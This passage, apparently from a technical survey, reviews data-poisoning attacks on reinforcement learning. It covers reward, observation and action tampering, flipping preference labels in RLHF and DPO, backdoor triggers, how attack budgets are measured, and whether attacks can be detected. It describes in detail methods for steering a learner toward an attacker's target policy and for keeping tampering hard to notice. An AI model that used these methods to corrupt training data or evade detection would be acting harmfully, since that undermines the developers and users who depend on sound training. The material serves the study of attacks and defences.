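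Xu and Singh had to modify the adaptive target attack to fit VA2C-P's limits before comparing the two against PPO on Swimmer. The modified attack did about as well as VA2C-P and ran about 50 times faster. The target policy in that test always took the same action.

Although the attack is called black-box, it can depend on access to the environment when the target policy is more capable. Xu and Singh generated their random target policies without any training, but they trained agents in the same environment to get the moderately good and expert ones. An attacker without this access would need another source for a capable policy.

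In *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments*, Li, Zhang and Wu (2024) call Xu and Singh's approach heuristic and try to calculate the smallest effective change. Their attacker can alter both the rewards and the next states the agent sees. It minimises the squared size of these changes while requiring the Q-value of every target action to exceed those of the other actions by a set margin. It estimates the unknown dynamics from the agent's experience, though it needs to know which states can follow each action. The method works for any learning algorithm, but it keeps separate variables for every state-action pair, so it has the same difficulty with large state spaces as the earlier tabular attacks. Li and colleagues tested it only in a maze.

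### Fixed datasets and human preferences

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset of recorded states, actions and rewards, and never acts during training. An attacker can alter all the rewards before training starts, but this does not change which states and actions the dataset contains. Online attacks need little poisoning because the learner soon stops taking penalised actions. An offline dataset, however, may already contain many examples of good behaviour, and the attacker has to alter the rewards for each one to make it look bad.

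*Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* adapts the adversarial MDP to this setting. Modern offline learners are "pessimistic", meaning that they avoid actions the dataset does not cover well. The paper therefore assumes that an efficient learner finds nearly the best policy among those the dataset supports. Its policy contrast attack tries to reverse the ranking of these policies:

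1. The attacker inverts every reward in a copy of the dataset and trains on it. The result is close to the worst policy that the data support.
2. It trains on the true rewards to obtain a good policy, sets the rewards for similar actions to a low value, and trains again to find a different good policy. It repeats this until it has five.
3. In the original dataset, it raises the rewards for actions close to the bad policy's and sets the rewards for actions close to any of the good policies' to a low value. If an action is close to both, it raises the reward.

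The bonus in the third step shrinks with distance from the bad policy's action, following the same linear idea as the adaptive target attack. The attacker does not need to know the learner's algorithm, and in the experiments it always used a different algorithm from the learner's. But it needs the whole dataset and enough computing power to train six policies.

The experiments used D4RL, a benchmark of recorded robot-control data on which a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. Each attack could change any one reward by at most twice the largest absolute reward in the dataset. The total change was capped at the amount produced by inverting 30% of the rewards at random, which is about 0.6 times the average absolute reward per data point. The paper compared policy contrast with this random inversion and with two attacks adapted from Xu and colleagues' online work, which promote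 or invert a random policy. It also inverted every reward, without a limit, to show roughly how much damage was possible. Scores are averages over five runs.

| Dataset and learner | Clean | Policy contrast | 30% inverted | Random policy promoted | Random policy inverted | All inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium-expert, TD3+BC | 91.0 | 76.2 | 89.8 | 89.0 | 81.3 | 13.1 |
| Hopper medium-expert, TD3+BC | 105.9 | 82.1 | 99.8 | 88.2 | 97.4 | 16.9 |
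| HalfCheetah medium-replay, IQL | 44.3 | 37.8 | 43.5 | 1.7 | 43.9 | 1.1 |
| Walker2d medium, CQL | 81.8 | 73.1 | 77.4 | 77.5 | 80.1 | 67.7 |
| Walker2d medium-replay, IQL | 80.2 | 31.9 | 78.7 | 60.2 | 37.5 | −0.2 |
| Hopper medium-replay, CQL | 85.2 | 30.3 | 25.1 | 86.1 | 19.2 | 0.7 |

Policy contrast lowered every score, by between 11% and 64%, and did the most damage on four of the six datasets. On HalfCheetah medium-replay, promoting a random policy was far more effective, leaving a score of 1.7, compared with 37.8 under policy contrast. On Hopper medium-replay, random inversion and inverting a random policy both did more damage than policy contrast. Policy contrast is therefore more consistent than the other attacks but not always better, and an attacker who can't test the result would not know which attack to choose.

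The data can protect a learner from poisoned rewards. "Medium" data come from a single moderately good policy, so a pessimistic learner has little bad behaviour to copy. CQL still scored 67.7 on Walker2d medium with the sign of every reward reversed. "Medium-replay" data come from the replay buffer of an agent in training and include its early failures. Reversing every reward in these data brought every score close to zero.

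The paper tests the attack on four learners trained on the same poisoned Hopper medium-expert data. All four did worse than on clean data, though AWAC's performance dropped much less than the others'. The attack was less effective when it only raised the bad policy's rewards or only lowered the good policies' rewards. A tighter limit on the change to each reward made the attack slightly stronger, because the attacker could spread the same total change over more data points.

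An attacker can also concentrate the budget on the data points that influence the learner most. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a formula that assigns the largest changes to data points with high temporal-difference error, where a Q estimate is far from the target used to update it.

An attacker can also poison human preference data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns from these comparisons to score answers, and the policy trains on the scores. By flipping some of the comparisons, an attacker can change the reward function for all of policy training without touching the reward channel. RankPoison, included in the survey by Wu and colleagues, attacks the reward model in this way. Nika et al. (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning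 from Human Preferences*, study an attacker who adds comparisons instead, and derive bounds on how many are needed to enforce a target policy. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, analyse flipped labels in direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. For policies that are log-linear in fixed features, they prove that flipping a label shifts the training gradient by a fixed vector, whatever the policy's current parameters. The attacker can therefore look for a set of flips whose shifts add up to the change it needs. Reaching the target policy exactly takes at least ‖g†‖/(2β) flips, where g† is the gradient of the clean loss at the target policy and β is the method's temperature setting, though there may be no set of flips that works. If ‖g†‖ is 20 and β is 0.1, the minimum is 100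 flips. For more general neural policies, the shift usually depends on the current parameters, so the attacker can't calculate it once in advance.

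## Changing observations and actions during training

An attacker positioned between the environment and the agent may be able to change observations and actions as well as rewards. The policy-gradient update sums terms of the form ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) × Gₜ. A false reward changes only the weight Gₜ, while a false observation or action changes sₜ or aₜ, and with it the direction in which the term moves the network's parameters.

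Reward poisoning changes which policy looks best, so a competent learner will seek out the behaviour the attacker wants. Altered observations leave the true rewards in place, so an agent tricked into a bad action still receives true evidence that the action was bad. Observation attacks work because neural networks are sensitive to small, carefully chosen changes in their input. Consider a score that adds up 25,600 pixel values, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. Shifting every pixel by 0.004 in the direction of its weight raises the score by about 10, while random shifts of the same size mostly cancel and typically move it by about 0.06. The fast gradient sign method applies the same idea to a network, shifting each input value according to the sign of its gradient. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) found that such changes sharply reduced the performance of trained policies,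 whatever the task or training algorithm, even when the changes were too small to interfere with human perception.

### Steering a DQN through its game frames

Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, applied the idea during training. Their victim is a DQN learning to play Pong. The attacker can change pixels but not the score. The attacker knows the input format, the reward function and roughly how often the DQN refreshes its frozen copy, but not the network's exact architecture or parameters.

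Before the attack, it trains a DQN of its own on the negated score, which gives a target policy that tries to lose. It also sets up a replica of the victim with random parameters. Then, at each step:

1. The attacker intercepts the next frames and looks up the target policy's action for them.
2. It computes a small change to the frames that gives this action the highest value in the replica.
3. It trains the replica on the altered transition and passes the altered frames to the victim.

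If the victim resembles the replica, it will prefer the target action too. The altered frames also enter the victim's training target, which is how the attack is supposed to influence what the victim learns.

Behzadan and Munir first tested the parts of their attack separately. At intervals during training, they took 100 random observations from the DQN's memory and altered them to try to make the network prefer a different, randomly chosen action. A saliency-map method, which changes the pixels with the most influence on the desired output, succeeded every time. The gradient-sign method's success rate fell by about 1% per 100,000 observations as training went on. More than 70% of the changes from either method also affected a second network, though it had a similar architecture and had trained on the same stored experience.

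In the full attack, which used the saliency-map method, the victim's reward soon fell below that of an unattacked DQN, and the victim kept losing for the rest of the experiment. Behzadan and Munir's *Models and Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Complex Adaptive Systems* (2017) reports that the two runs diverged at 12 epochs.

The victim's low reward is weak evidence that it learned the target policy. The paper doesn't report how often the victim chose the target action, and an agent that has learned nothing also loses at Pong. The attacker altered the frames throughout the run, and the victim was never tested on clean ones. The low reward could therefore come from misleading the victim at every step, as in a test-time attack, with little lasting change to its policy.

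Sun and colleagues object that the method treats actions like labels in a classification problem and ignores their effect on later states. In Pong, whether the paddle reaches the ball depends on many earlier moves. The target policy reflects this because it was trained to lose whole games, but the attacker chooses each perturbation only for its effect on the next action and has no way to tell which frames matter most.

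A follow-up experiment did include clean frames, although its attack was untargeted. In *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, Behzadan and Munir (2017) waited until DQN agents had nearly converged on Breakout and Pong, then applied the gradient-sign method to a random share of their training frames. The attacker could see the network's parameters. When the attacker altered 20% or 40% of the frames, performance fell and then recovered, and the recovered agents played almost as well as before on clean frames. When it altered 80% or 100%, the agents did not recover during the experiment and also played badly on clean frames.

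Altered observations can therefore do lasting damage to a DQN, but in these tests the attacker had to alter most of the frames. Behzadan and Munir suggest that recovery begins once the replay buffer holds enough altered frames for the agent to learn from them. The true score probably helps, because the agent can use it to learn which actions work on those frames. The agents trained under attack also withstood test-time attacks better than ordinary agents, so a failed poisoning attempt can leave the victim more robust.

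### Agents that sample their actions

A DQN normally takes its highest-valued action, so the attacker only has to raise the target action's value slightly above the others. Most policy-gradient agents instead sample from their action probabilities. As Sun and colleagues point out, a perturbation that raises the target action's probability to 0.51 still leaves a 0.49 chance of another action. Over ten such steps, the agent would have only about a 0.1% chance of taking the target action every time.

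Sun and colleagues adapted Behzadan and Munir's approach to policy-gradient learners and tested it on CartPole and LunarLander. The target policy in both was to always go right. The attacker replaces each new observation s with

s̃ = s + κ sign(∇ₛ π(a† | s)),

where a† is the target action and κ is the amount by which each number changes. To make the baseline stronger, they let the attacker use the learner's real parameters instead of a replica. The learner still failed to choose the target action in most cases, even when the attacker had much more power than VA2C-P, which succeeded whether it altered observations, actions or rewards. The paper plots these results without giving a table.

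The 0.51 argument explains why a slight push is not enough, but a larger push could raise the probability to 0.99. Two other features of the test may have contributed to the failure. First, CartPole's observations have only four numbers and LunarLander's have eight, and the gradient-sign method has less advantage over random changes when there are few inputs. In the pixel example, the chosen change was about 160 times as effective as a typical random one, but with four inputs it would be only twice as effective. Second, the target policy in CartPole drops the pole, so the true rewards discourage the learner from adopting it. Testing the same attack on a policy-gradient agent that learns from images would help show how much of the failure comes from sampling.

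Sampling does not protect an agent from observation poisoning in general. The gradient-sign attack tries to control the agent's next action, while VA2C-P alters a finished rollout to control the next update. Foley, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Execute Order 66*, also aimed at the update and succeeded against PPO agents playing Atari games. Their attacker wants the agent to take a chosen action in one particular state. Using the agent's parameters, it computes the gradient g† of a loss that falls as this action becomes more likely there. It then searches for small pixel changes in the training observations that turn PPO's own gradient g in the same direction, by minimising

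1 − (g · g†)/(‖g‖ ‖g†‖).

This method, called gradient alignment, leaves the rewards and actions unchanged. In the target state from the submarine game Seaquest, unpoisoned agents moved left with a probability of 0.1%. When the attacker altered a quarter of the training observations, changing each colour value by at most 1 on a scale of 0 to 255, the probability rose to 77%. With changes of up to 8, it rose to 93%. These figures are averages over ten agents. The attack also reduced the average score per episode from 1,696 to 1,126 with the smaller changes and to 948 with the larger ones.

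The attack depends on access to the agent. When Foley and colleagues computed the changes on a separate Breakout agent, the victim's probability of taking the target action was 0% for all four target actions, even though they had altered all of its training data by up to 8. They suspect that the two agents differed too much in their starting parameters and stage of training. Behzadan and Munir's 70% transfer rate concerned a network's immediate choice of action, so it is weak evidence about whether a perturbation designed to steer one agent's update will steer another's.

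### Recorded and executed actions

An attacker can interfere with actions in two ways. It can edit the action in the learner's stored data, or it can make the environment execute a different action from the one the learner chose. Sun and colleagues show that both can produce the same training data. Suppose that in state s, action A earns a reward of 1 and leads to state s′:

- The learner takes A, and the attacker changes the record to B. The stored transition is (s, B, 1, s′).
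- The learner chooses B, but the attacker makes the environment execute A. The stored transition is again (s, B, 1, s′).

Either way, the learner credits B with the results of A. In the earlier example with two samples of each action, a clean update raised P(A) from 0.50 to 0.62. If the attacker relabels one of the A samples as B, each action gets credit for one reward of 1, and P(A) stays at 0.50. Relabelling both A samples lowers P(A) to 0.38, the same result as swapping the two actions' rewards.

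Editing records and disturbing execution can produce the same transition, but one attacker may have more chances to do so than the other. If the learner chooses A with probability 0.95, an attacker who edits records can do this on 95% of steps, while one who disturbs execution can do so only on the 5% where the learner chooses B. Sun and colleagues therefore assume that the policy gives every action some probability.

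Changes to recorded actions are also easier to detect than changes to executed ones. A learner can check its records against the actions it chose, but it may not detect that the environment executed a different action. Sun and colleagues give the example of a force on a car's steering wheel that turns it 100 degrees instead of the intended 90. They consider edited records trivial to defend against, so their framework includes only changes to executed actions.

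### Attacks that use more than one channel

Sun and colleagues also tested an attacker that could change observations, actions and rewards. At each update, it estimates how far it could move the policy through each of these channels, given a separate power limit for each, and attacks the most vulnerable one. This mixed attack significantly outperformed attacks that always used the same channel, though the only evidence is a single plot, and the size of the gain isn't reported. The mixed attacker also had access to more channels than the attackers it was compared with. A control that switched between channels at random would have shown how much of the gain came from choosing the most vulnerable one.

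In *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022) prove that in some environments, an attacker targeting a tabular learner can make the target policy optimal by changing both rewards and actions, but not by changing either alone. The proof assumes that every reward, true or false, must lie between 0 and 1. It also assumes that the attacker may interfere only when the learner departs from the target policy, as in the adaptive target attack.

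A two-step task shows how an attack that only changes rewards can fail when those changes are limited. Suppose the target policy earns 0.1 in the first room and 0.1 in the second. A different first action leads to another room, where the target action earns 1. The attacker can lower the reward for that first action to 0 but no further, and it may not change the later reward of 1. Deviating is therefore still worth 1, compared with 0.2 for the target policy. Replacing the agent's actions fails when the target action is already the worst one in a state, because no substitute can make deviating worse than following the target.

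Rangi and colleagues' combined attack replaces any non-target action the learner chooses with the target action and sets the reward for that step to 0. In the two-step task, the departure now leads to the poor second room and earns 0.1 in total, so the target policy is better. The attack needs no knowledge of the environment and works on any learner whose regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. The total amount of tampering grows at the same rate. If false rewards can take any value, reward poisoning alone is enough.

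The proof does not cover neural networks, but the limit on rewards is relevant to them. The standard DQN for Atari clips every reward to between −1 and 1, so an attacker cannot use a very large penalty to outweigh later rewards.

### No comparison at matched cost

Sun and colleagues measure poison power differently for observations and rewards, so their results do not show which is easier to attack. By their formulas, shifting all 100 observations in a rollout by some distance uses ten times as much power as shifting all 100 rewards by the same amount. Their measure for actions is unclear. They write that a power of 0.1 allows the attacker to flip 10% of CartPole's actions, but their formula would allow only one flip in a rollout of 100.

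No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare reward and observation poisoning at matched cost in targeted attacks on online deep learners. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues set other channels aside as "orthogonal" to their work on rewards. The nearest comparisons come from research on defences against corrupted data, where the corruption is untargeted:

- *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) corrupts either rewards or next states at set rates, for agents that start from a fixed dataset and continue training online.
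- *ADG* (2025) corrupts 30% of an offline dataset, altering either the states alone or the states, actions and rewards together, so it does not isolate the effect of rewards.
- *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) also corrupts 30% of the data, in either the observations or a mixture of all three.

Attacks that corrupt the same share of the data can still differ in how much they change, since one altered transition may involve a single reward or thousands of pixels. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a benchmark that can disturb observations, rewards, actions and the environment separately, could be used for a fairer test. Researchers would still have to decide how much change to an observation is equivalent to a given change in reward. Rangi and colleagues make a similar choice for actions. When they measure the total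 size of their combined attack, they count one replaced action as a reward change of 1, the largest their setting allows.

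## What a limited budget and a successful attack mean

Researchers usually describe these attacks as effective on a "limited budget", but they don't all limit the same thing, so an attack can be small by one measure and large by another. They also define success differently.

### Six ways to count the cost

Let Δₜ be the change to the reward at step t of a training run with T steps.

- The poisoned-update budget C counts the updates, out of K, whose rollouts the attacker may alter. C/K is their share.
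- Poison power ε is the largest root-mean-square change allowed within one altered rollout.
- The step bound B is the largest |Δₜ| at any step.
- The corrupted-step share F is the fraction of steps at which Δₜ is not zero.
- The total perturbation S is the sum of |Δₜ| over the whole run, and S/T is its average per step.
- A per-episode cap limits the sum of |Δₜ| within any one episode.

Sun and colleagues limit C and ε. Xu and colleagues limit B, F and the change per episode, while Xu and Singh limit B and S.

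Imagine a training run of 1,000 episodes, each exactly 1,000 steps long, in which the agent updates after every episode. The attacker subtracts a total of 250,000 from the rewards. Here are three ways to do it:

| What the attacker changes | C/K | ε | B | F | S/T | Most in one episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every reward, by 0.25 | 100% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 100% | 0.25 | 250 |
| Ten rewards in each episode, by 25 | 100% | 2.5 | 25 | 1% | 0.25 | 250 |
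| Every reward in ten episodes, by 25 | 1% | 25 | 25 | 1% | 0.25 | 25,000 |

All three attacks have the same S. The first looks tiny when measured by its step bound but enormous when measured by its share of corrupted steps. The third alters only 1% of updates but requires 100 times the poison power of the first. Their effects on the learner would also differ. Subtracting 0.25 from every reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged because all episodes have the same length. Ten large penalties per episode can change the ranking if the attacker ties them to particular actions. Poisoning ten whole episodes leaves 990 clean ones in which the agent can recover.

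The measures constrain each other slightly. S/T can't exceed F × B, and ε never needs to be larger than B. But a small ε still allows large changes to individual rewards. An attacker who changes only one reward in a 1,000-step rollout can change it by up to √1,000 × ε, or about 32ε.

The measure also determines which attack is best. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* assumes that the damage from changing a data point is the size of the change times the point's temporal-difference error. Suppose two points have errors of 4 and 3. If the squared changes may add up to at most 25, the best attack changes the points by 4 and 3, in proportion to their errors, which is the paper's solution. If the changes themselves may add up to at most 5, the best attack changes only the first point, by 5. If the only limit is 5 per point, the best attack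 changes both by 5.

Some limits are looser than a fixed cap. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) studies attacks during use on agents that adapt from their recent experience. Its attacker alters rewards at a set fraction of steps, but exceeding its other budgets only incurs a penalty. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues require only that the total change to rewards grow more slowly than the number of episodes. This rules out attacks that must continue at the same rate forever, but the total in any particular run can still be large. For their black-box attack, the bound on this total is proportional to the number of episodes to the power 3/4, multiplied by the episode length to the power 5/2 and by other factors. For 20,000 episodes of 200 steps, those two factors alone give about 950 million. Rewards in their setting lie between 0 and 1, so even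 changing every reward as much as possible would give a total of only 4 million.

### Penalties beside ordinary rewards

Whether a step bound of 20 is large depends on the agent's normal reward per step. As a reference point for the adaptive target attack, the table divides the returns of the expert target policies by the episode length, assuming 500 steps for CartPole and 1,000 for the robots. The last column gives the average change in reward per step when the attacker's target was the expert policy.

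| Task | Expert's reward per step | Largest penalty (B) | Penalty ÷ reward | S/T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 1.0 | 5 | 5.0 | 1.2 |
| Hopper | 3.6 | 20 | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| Walker2d | 4.6 | 30 | 6.5 | 9.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 12.8 | 50 | 3.9 | plotted only |

The largest penalties are four to six and a half times an expert's reward per step. On the first three tasks, even the average change is larger than the expert's reward, and on Walker2d it is almost double. For HalfCheetah, Xu and Singh also tested hard limits, the highest of which allowed an average change of 7.5 per step, or 59% of the expert's reward. It is hard to call these budgets small, although the same attack needed much smaller ones for some other targets.

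Xu and colleagues defend using a large per-step bound, B. They set B above the gap between the best and worst episode returns divided by the maximum episode length, because a smaller B might not influence learning under any attack. Their values of B are 3.3 to 6.7 times this threshold. The reasoning is sound for an attacker who only penalises actions, since one penalty may have to outweigh many later rewards.

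The other defence is that the attacker rarely has to use such a large penalty, because the agent soon avoids the actions that trigger it. The results for action evasion on Hopper support this well. The attack that ruined TD3's performance changed rewards by an average of 0.25 per step, about 7% of what TD3 earned without an attack.

The claim of a limited budget is much less convincing for the adaptive target attack. That attack's penalty is B times the distance from the target action, so S/T equals B × M, where M is the average action mismatch. On Hopper, M is 0.21 and B is 20, which gives the 4.2 in the table. The share of corrupted steps, F, is also high. With discrete actions, the attacker changes a reward exactly when the agent misses the target, so F equals M, which was 24% on CartPole with the expert target. With continuous actions, the agent almost never hits the target exactly, so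 the attacker changes nearly every reward, though the changes shrink as the agent gets closer to the target.

The per-episode cap also has problems. Xu and colleagues say they keep it below the gap between the best and worst episode returns, but their listed settings do so on only five of eight tasks. The cap exceeds the gap on MountainCar (200 against 100) and Acrobot (500 against 400), and equals it on CartPole (500). The cap is also the same however long an episode lasts. On Hopper it is 2,500, enough for penalties of 25 on 100 steps. That is a tenth of the steps in a full episode, but an untrained agent that falls over after 50 steps could receive a penalty at every step. In tests on Acrobot and MountainCar, changing the cap made little difference to the damage unless the cap was very small.

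### What each measure of success leaves out

Xu and Singh measure an attack's success by M, averaged over the whole of training, because there is no agreed rule for deciding which policy counts as the final result of a training run. But this average doesn't distinguish an agent that learns the target policy slowly from one that never learns it fully. M is 0.1 for an agent that picks the wrong action half the time for the first fifth of training and then copies the target perfectly, and also for an agent that gets one action in ten wrong throughout training.

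For continuous actions, M also needs a baseline. Hopper's agent sets three torques, each between −1 and 1. A uniformly random action has an average mismatch of 0.28 with a target in the middle of the range and 0.55 with a target at one of its corners. Depending on the target, a mismatch of 0.3 could be a real success or no better than chance. Reporting the mismatch of an unattacked agent, as Xu and Singh do, helps distinguish these cases.

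Sun and colleagues report the share of the agent's actions that are target actions. With discrete actions, this is the complement of M over the same period, so it has the same weakness of counting every action equally, regardless of how much depends on it.

Suppose a delivery robot passes ten junctions on each trip, and an attacker wants it to take its normal route at the first nine and turn into a restricted loading bay at the tenth. A robot that follows the normal route and drives past the bay matches 90% of the target actions, the same as a robot that nobody had attacked. A robot that takes a harmless detour at the second junction, rejoins the route and turns into the bay also matches 90%, but in this case the attack has succeeded. A better measure would count only the states in which the target policy differs from the clean agent's policy. The first robot would then score zero, and the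 second would score 100% because its detour still led to the bay.

Researchers can exclude the effects of early training and exploration by testing the final policy with exploration switched off, but the result still depends on which states they test. If they use only states from the agent's own episodes, they will miss any target state that the agent no longer reaches. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues use a stricter formal definition, which covers every state that the target policy visits.

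The plots, however, show the distance between the weights of the agent's network and those of the target policy's network. If that distance is zero, the policies are the same, but a large distance is only weak evidence that they differ. Swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, changes a network's weights but not its actions. An agent could therefore behave exactly like the target while its weights stay far away, so the separate check of the agent's behaviour is better evidence that an attack failed.

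Loss of true return is the obvious measure for an untargeted attack, but papers calculate it in different ways. Sun and colleagues average the reward over training, whereas Xu and colleagues use the performance of the best policy from any epoch. Suppose an agent earns nothing in the first half of training and 3,500 per episode in the second, while a clean agent earns 3,500 almost from the start. The attack reduces the return by about half under the first method and not at all under the second.

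Loss of return can be a misleading measure of a targeted attack's success. If the target is an expert policy, an agent that adopts it perfectly loses no return, even though the attack has fully succeeded. The loss is large when the agent learns nothing, but the attack has then failed because the agent hasn't adopted the target policy.

Backdoor attacks need two measures, one with the trigger present and one without it. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024) defines attack success as the probability that the agent takes the target action when the trigger is added to a state, averaged over all states. It defines stealth as a small difference between the poisoned and clean agents' expected returns when the trigger is absent. It also limits the poisoning rate, the share of training steps at which the attacker may insert the trigger.

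A high success rate means that the trigger controls the agent's next action, but that action may be harmless. Steering left for one step may make no difference on an empty road. The rate also needs to be compared with that of a clean agent, which may already choose the target action in many states. An average over all states can also hide a failure in the few states where the attacker would want to use the trigger, as it did for the delivery robot.

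### What would make an attack hard to notice

Researchers often justify limited budgets by saying that they make attacks harder to detect. Xu and Singh limit B and S for this reason, and Xu and colleagues argue that an attack exceeding their limits would be easy to detect. Neither paper tests a detector. The abstract of *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* claims that its attack evades statistical and spectral defences, but the paper reports no detection experiment.

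The stealthiest attack depends on what the defender checks. In the imagined training run, subtracting 0.25 from every reward produces no outliers but shifts the average. If ordinary rewards are independent with a standard deviation of 1, the average of a 1,000-step episode has a standard error of about 0.03, so the shift would be clear to someone who knew the correct average. In practice, the average also changes as the agent learns, which makes the shift harder to recognize. Individual penalties of 25 are easy to spot, even though the attack has the same S. But if the attacker concentrates them in ten episodes, a check of randomly sampled episodes would usually miss them.

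The adaptive target attack is obvious in the rewards the agent receives. Every true reward on CartPole is +1, so any change is visible, and the agent receives −4 for a non-target action. With the expert target, the average reward over training would be 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, in a task that never gives a negative reward. If the agent never earned more per step than the expert on Hopper, the average there would be at most 3.6 − 4.2 = −0.6. A user who looked at the average would probably investigate.

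The return curve is a less reliable sign of tampering. Because target actions keep their true rewards, an agent that has fully adopted an expert target shows a normal, high return. An untargeted attack lowers the true return, but a user without a clean run for comparison may blame the training code. The 15% loss that Xu and colleagues measured under VA2C-P on Swimmer could easily be mistaken for an implementation problem. But if the user can score the same episodes independently, any difference from the recorded rewards directly reveals the tampering.

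The easiest defence is to check that rewards lie within the environment's normal range. On the Atari game Q*bert, Rathbun and colleagues found that two earlier backdoor attacks produced rewards as high as +6 and as low as −5, although the true rewards lay between 0 and 1. Flagging any reward outside this range catches both attacks with no false alarms, and clipping rewards to the range makes both attacks fail.

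An attacker who keeps rewards within the range may be unable to plant a backdoor by changing rewards alone. In an example from the same paper, one action leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, while the target action ends the episode with no reward. With γ = 0.99, the first action is worth 99. The attacker can change rewards only in states that contain the trigger, so the reward for the target action would have to exceed 99, but the range allows at most 1. An ordinary reward poisoner could lower each later reward from 1 to 0 and give the target action a reward of 1. All of these rewards would stay within the range, but the attacker would have to change many more of them.

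Rathbun and colleagues solve the problem by also editing the actions in the agent's stored data, so that the target action is credited with a good outcome. The attack's rewards pass the range check, but the simple check of recorded actions that Sun and colleagues describe could detect the edited actions.

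## How reliably agents adopt a target policy in control tasks

Targeted attacks on control tasks usually move a deep learner towards the attacker's target policy, but how far depends heavily on the target. Agents copied simple or untrained targets closely. On walking robots with more capable targets, their behavior remained far from the target policy on average over training. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with VA2C-P and the adaptive target attack.

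### Always go right

In Sun and colleagues' experiments, VA2C-P made agents adopt the target policy of always going right on CartPole and LunarLander, whichever channel it altered. Their evidence is plots of the share of actions that matched this policy, averaged over ten runs.

The plots are meaningful only when compared with a baseline. An agent that balances the pole on CartPole pushes right about half the time, so only a share of right pushes well above 50% suggests that the attack worked. LunarLander has four actions, so an agent that chose at random would match the target 25% of the time.

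An agent that always pushes right on CartPole drops the pole after about ten steps. The attack therefore made the learner lose nearly all of its true reward, which ordinary training would not do.

Always taking the same action is about the easiest policy to teach a network. The last layer of a policy network normally has one bias per action, which raises or lowers that action's score in every state. If two actions otherwise have equal scores, raising one's bias by 3 gives it a probability of 95% in every state. Training a network on one state also changes its behavior in others, which can undo a more complicated policy but helps here because the attacker wants the same action in all of them. Xu and Singh call such targets naive and unrepresentative of practical attacks.

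### Random, medium and expert targets

Xu and Singh tested the adaptive target attack with random, medium and expert target policies. The random policies usually performed badly, and the medium ones fell between the random and expert ones. On Hopper, for example, the medium policy's reward was 1,801 per episode and the expert's was 3,562. For each task in the table, the medium and expert policies came from agents that used a different algorithm from the victim's.

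The table gives the action mismatch M, averaged over training and ten runs, with confidence intervals from the 2023 version. The largest penalty was 5 on Acrobot and CartPole, 20 on Hopper and 30 on Walker2d, with no limit on the total penalty.

| Task and learner | Target | M without attack | M with attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot, double DQN | random | 0.68 ± 0.01 | 0.02 ± 0.01 |
| | medium | 0.36 ± 0.01 | 0.08 ± 0.01 |
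| | expert | 0.33 ± 0.01 | 0.09 ± 0.01 |
| CartPole, dueling DQN | random | 0.53 ± 0.03 | 0.11 ± 0.08 |
| | medium | 0.41 ± 0.02 | 0.23 ± 0.06 |
| | expert | 0.44 ± 0.02 | 0.24 ± 0.10 |
| Hopper, DDPG | random | 0.42 ± 0.04 | 0.08 ± 0.01 |
| | medium | 0.54 ± 0.08 | 0.17 ± 0.01 |
| | expert | 0.52 ± 0.02 | 0.21 ± 0.01 |
| Walker2d, SAC | random | 0.31 ± 0.01 | 0.10 ± 0.01 |
| | medium | 0.50 ± 0.02 | 0.33 ± 0.02 |
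| | expert | 0.54 ± 0.02 | 0.30 ± 0.01 |

The attack reduced the mismatch in all twelve cases, by 34% to 97%. The intervals with and without the attack did not overlap in any case, so the attack had a real effect on every task. Xu and Singh's 2025 journal version also reports that the attack led agents to various target policies across a range of environments and learners.

The attack's effect varied more between runs on CartPole than on the other tasks. With the random target, the mismatch averaged 0.11. Ten runs at 0.11 would give that average, but so would eight at 0.01 and two at 0.5. The wide interval shows that the runs differed, so the attack may have failed in a few of them. This variation matters to an attacker on a live system, who gets only one run.

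Each task in the table has only one learner, so the results can't show which algorithms are easiest to steer. Walker2d had the highest mismatches, but the cause could be the task or its learner, SAC, which keeps its actions random by design.

For the robots, M is half the torque error per joint if the error is the same on every joint. The Walker2d agent with the expert target had a mismatch of 0.30, so it missed the target torque by something like 0.6 per joint, on a scale from −1 to 1. A robot with errors that large would be unlikely to walk like the expert. Either the agent's policy was much better late in training than on average, or the agent never learned the target properly.

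### Why agents copied capable targets less closely

Random targets had the lowest mismatch on every task. This is surprising at first, because the true rewards favour the expert's behaviour and usually discourage the random policy's.

The penalty is large enough that the best policy in the altered environment is almost exactly the expert's, so too small a penalty does not explain the difference. The target becomes optimal once the penalty outweighs whatever the agent could gain by departing from it, and an agent can gain little by departing from an expert. Suppose that some policy on Hopper earned 100 more than the expert over 1,000 steps. With a penalty of 20, that policy would have to stay within an average distance of 0.005 from the expert's actions to keep a higher total reward. The DDPG agent's mismatch of 0.21 therefore means that it learned the best policy slowly or incompletely.

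Because the mismatch is averaged over training, it is hard to tell whether an attacked agent had fully adopted its target by the end. On CartPole, the mismatch with the expert was 0.44 without an attack. If the attacked agent's mismatch had started there and fallen linearly to zero, it would have averaged 0.22, close to the 0.24 in the table. On Walker2d with the medium target, a linear fall from 0.50 would have to end at about 0.16 to give the average of 0.33. The true curves may have had other shapes, but the Walker2d agent probably still differed from its target at the end.

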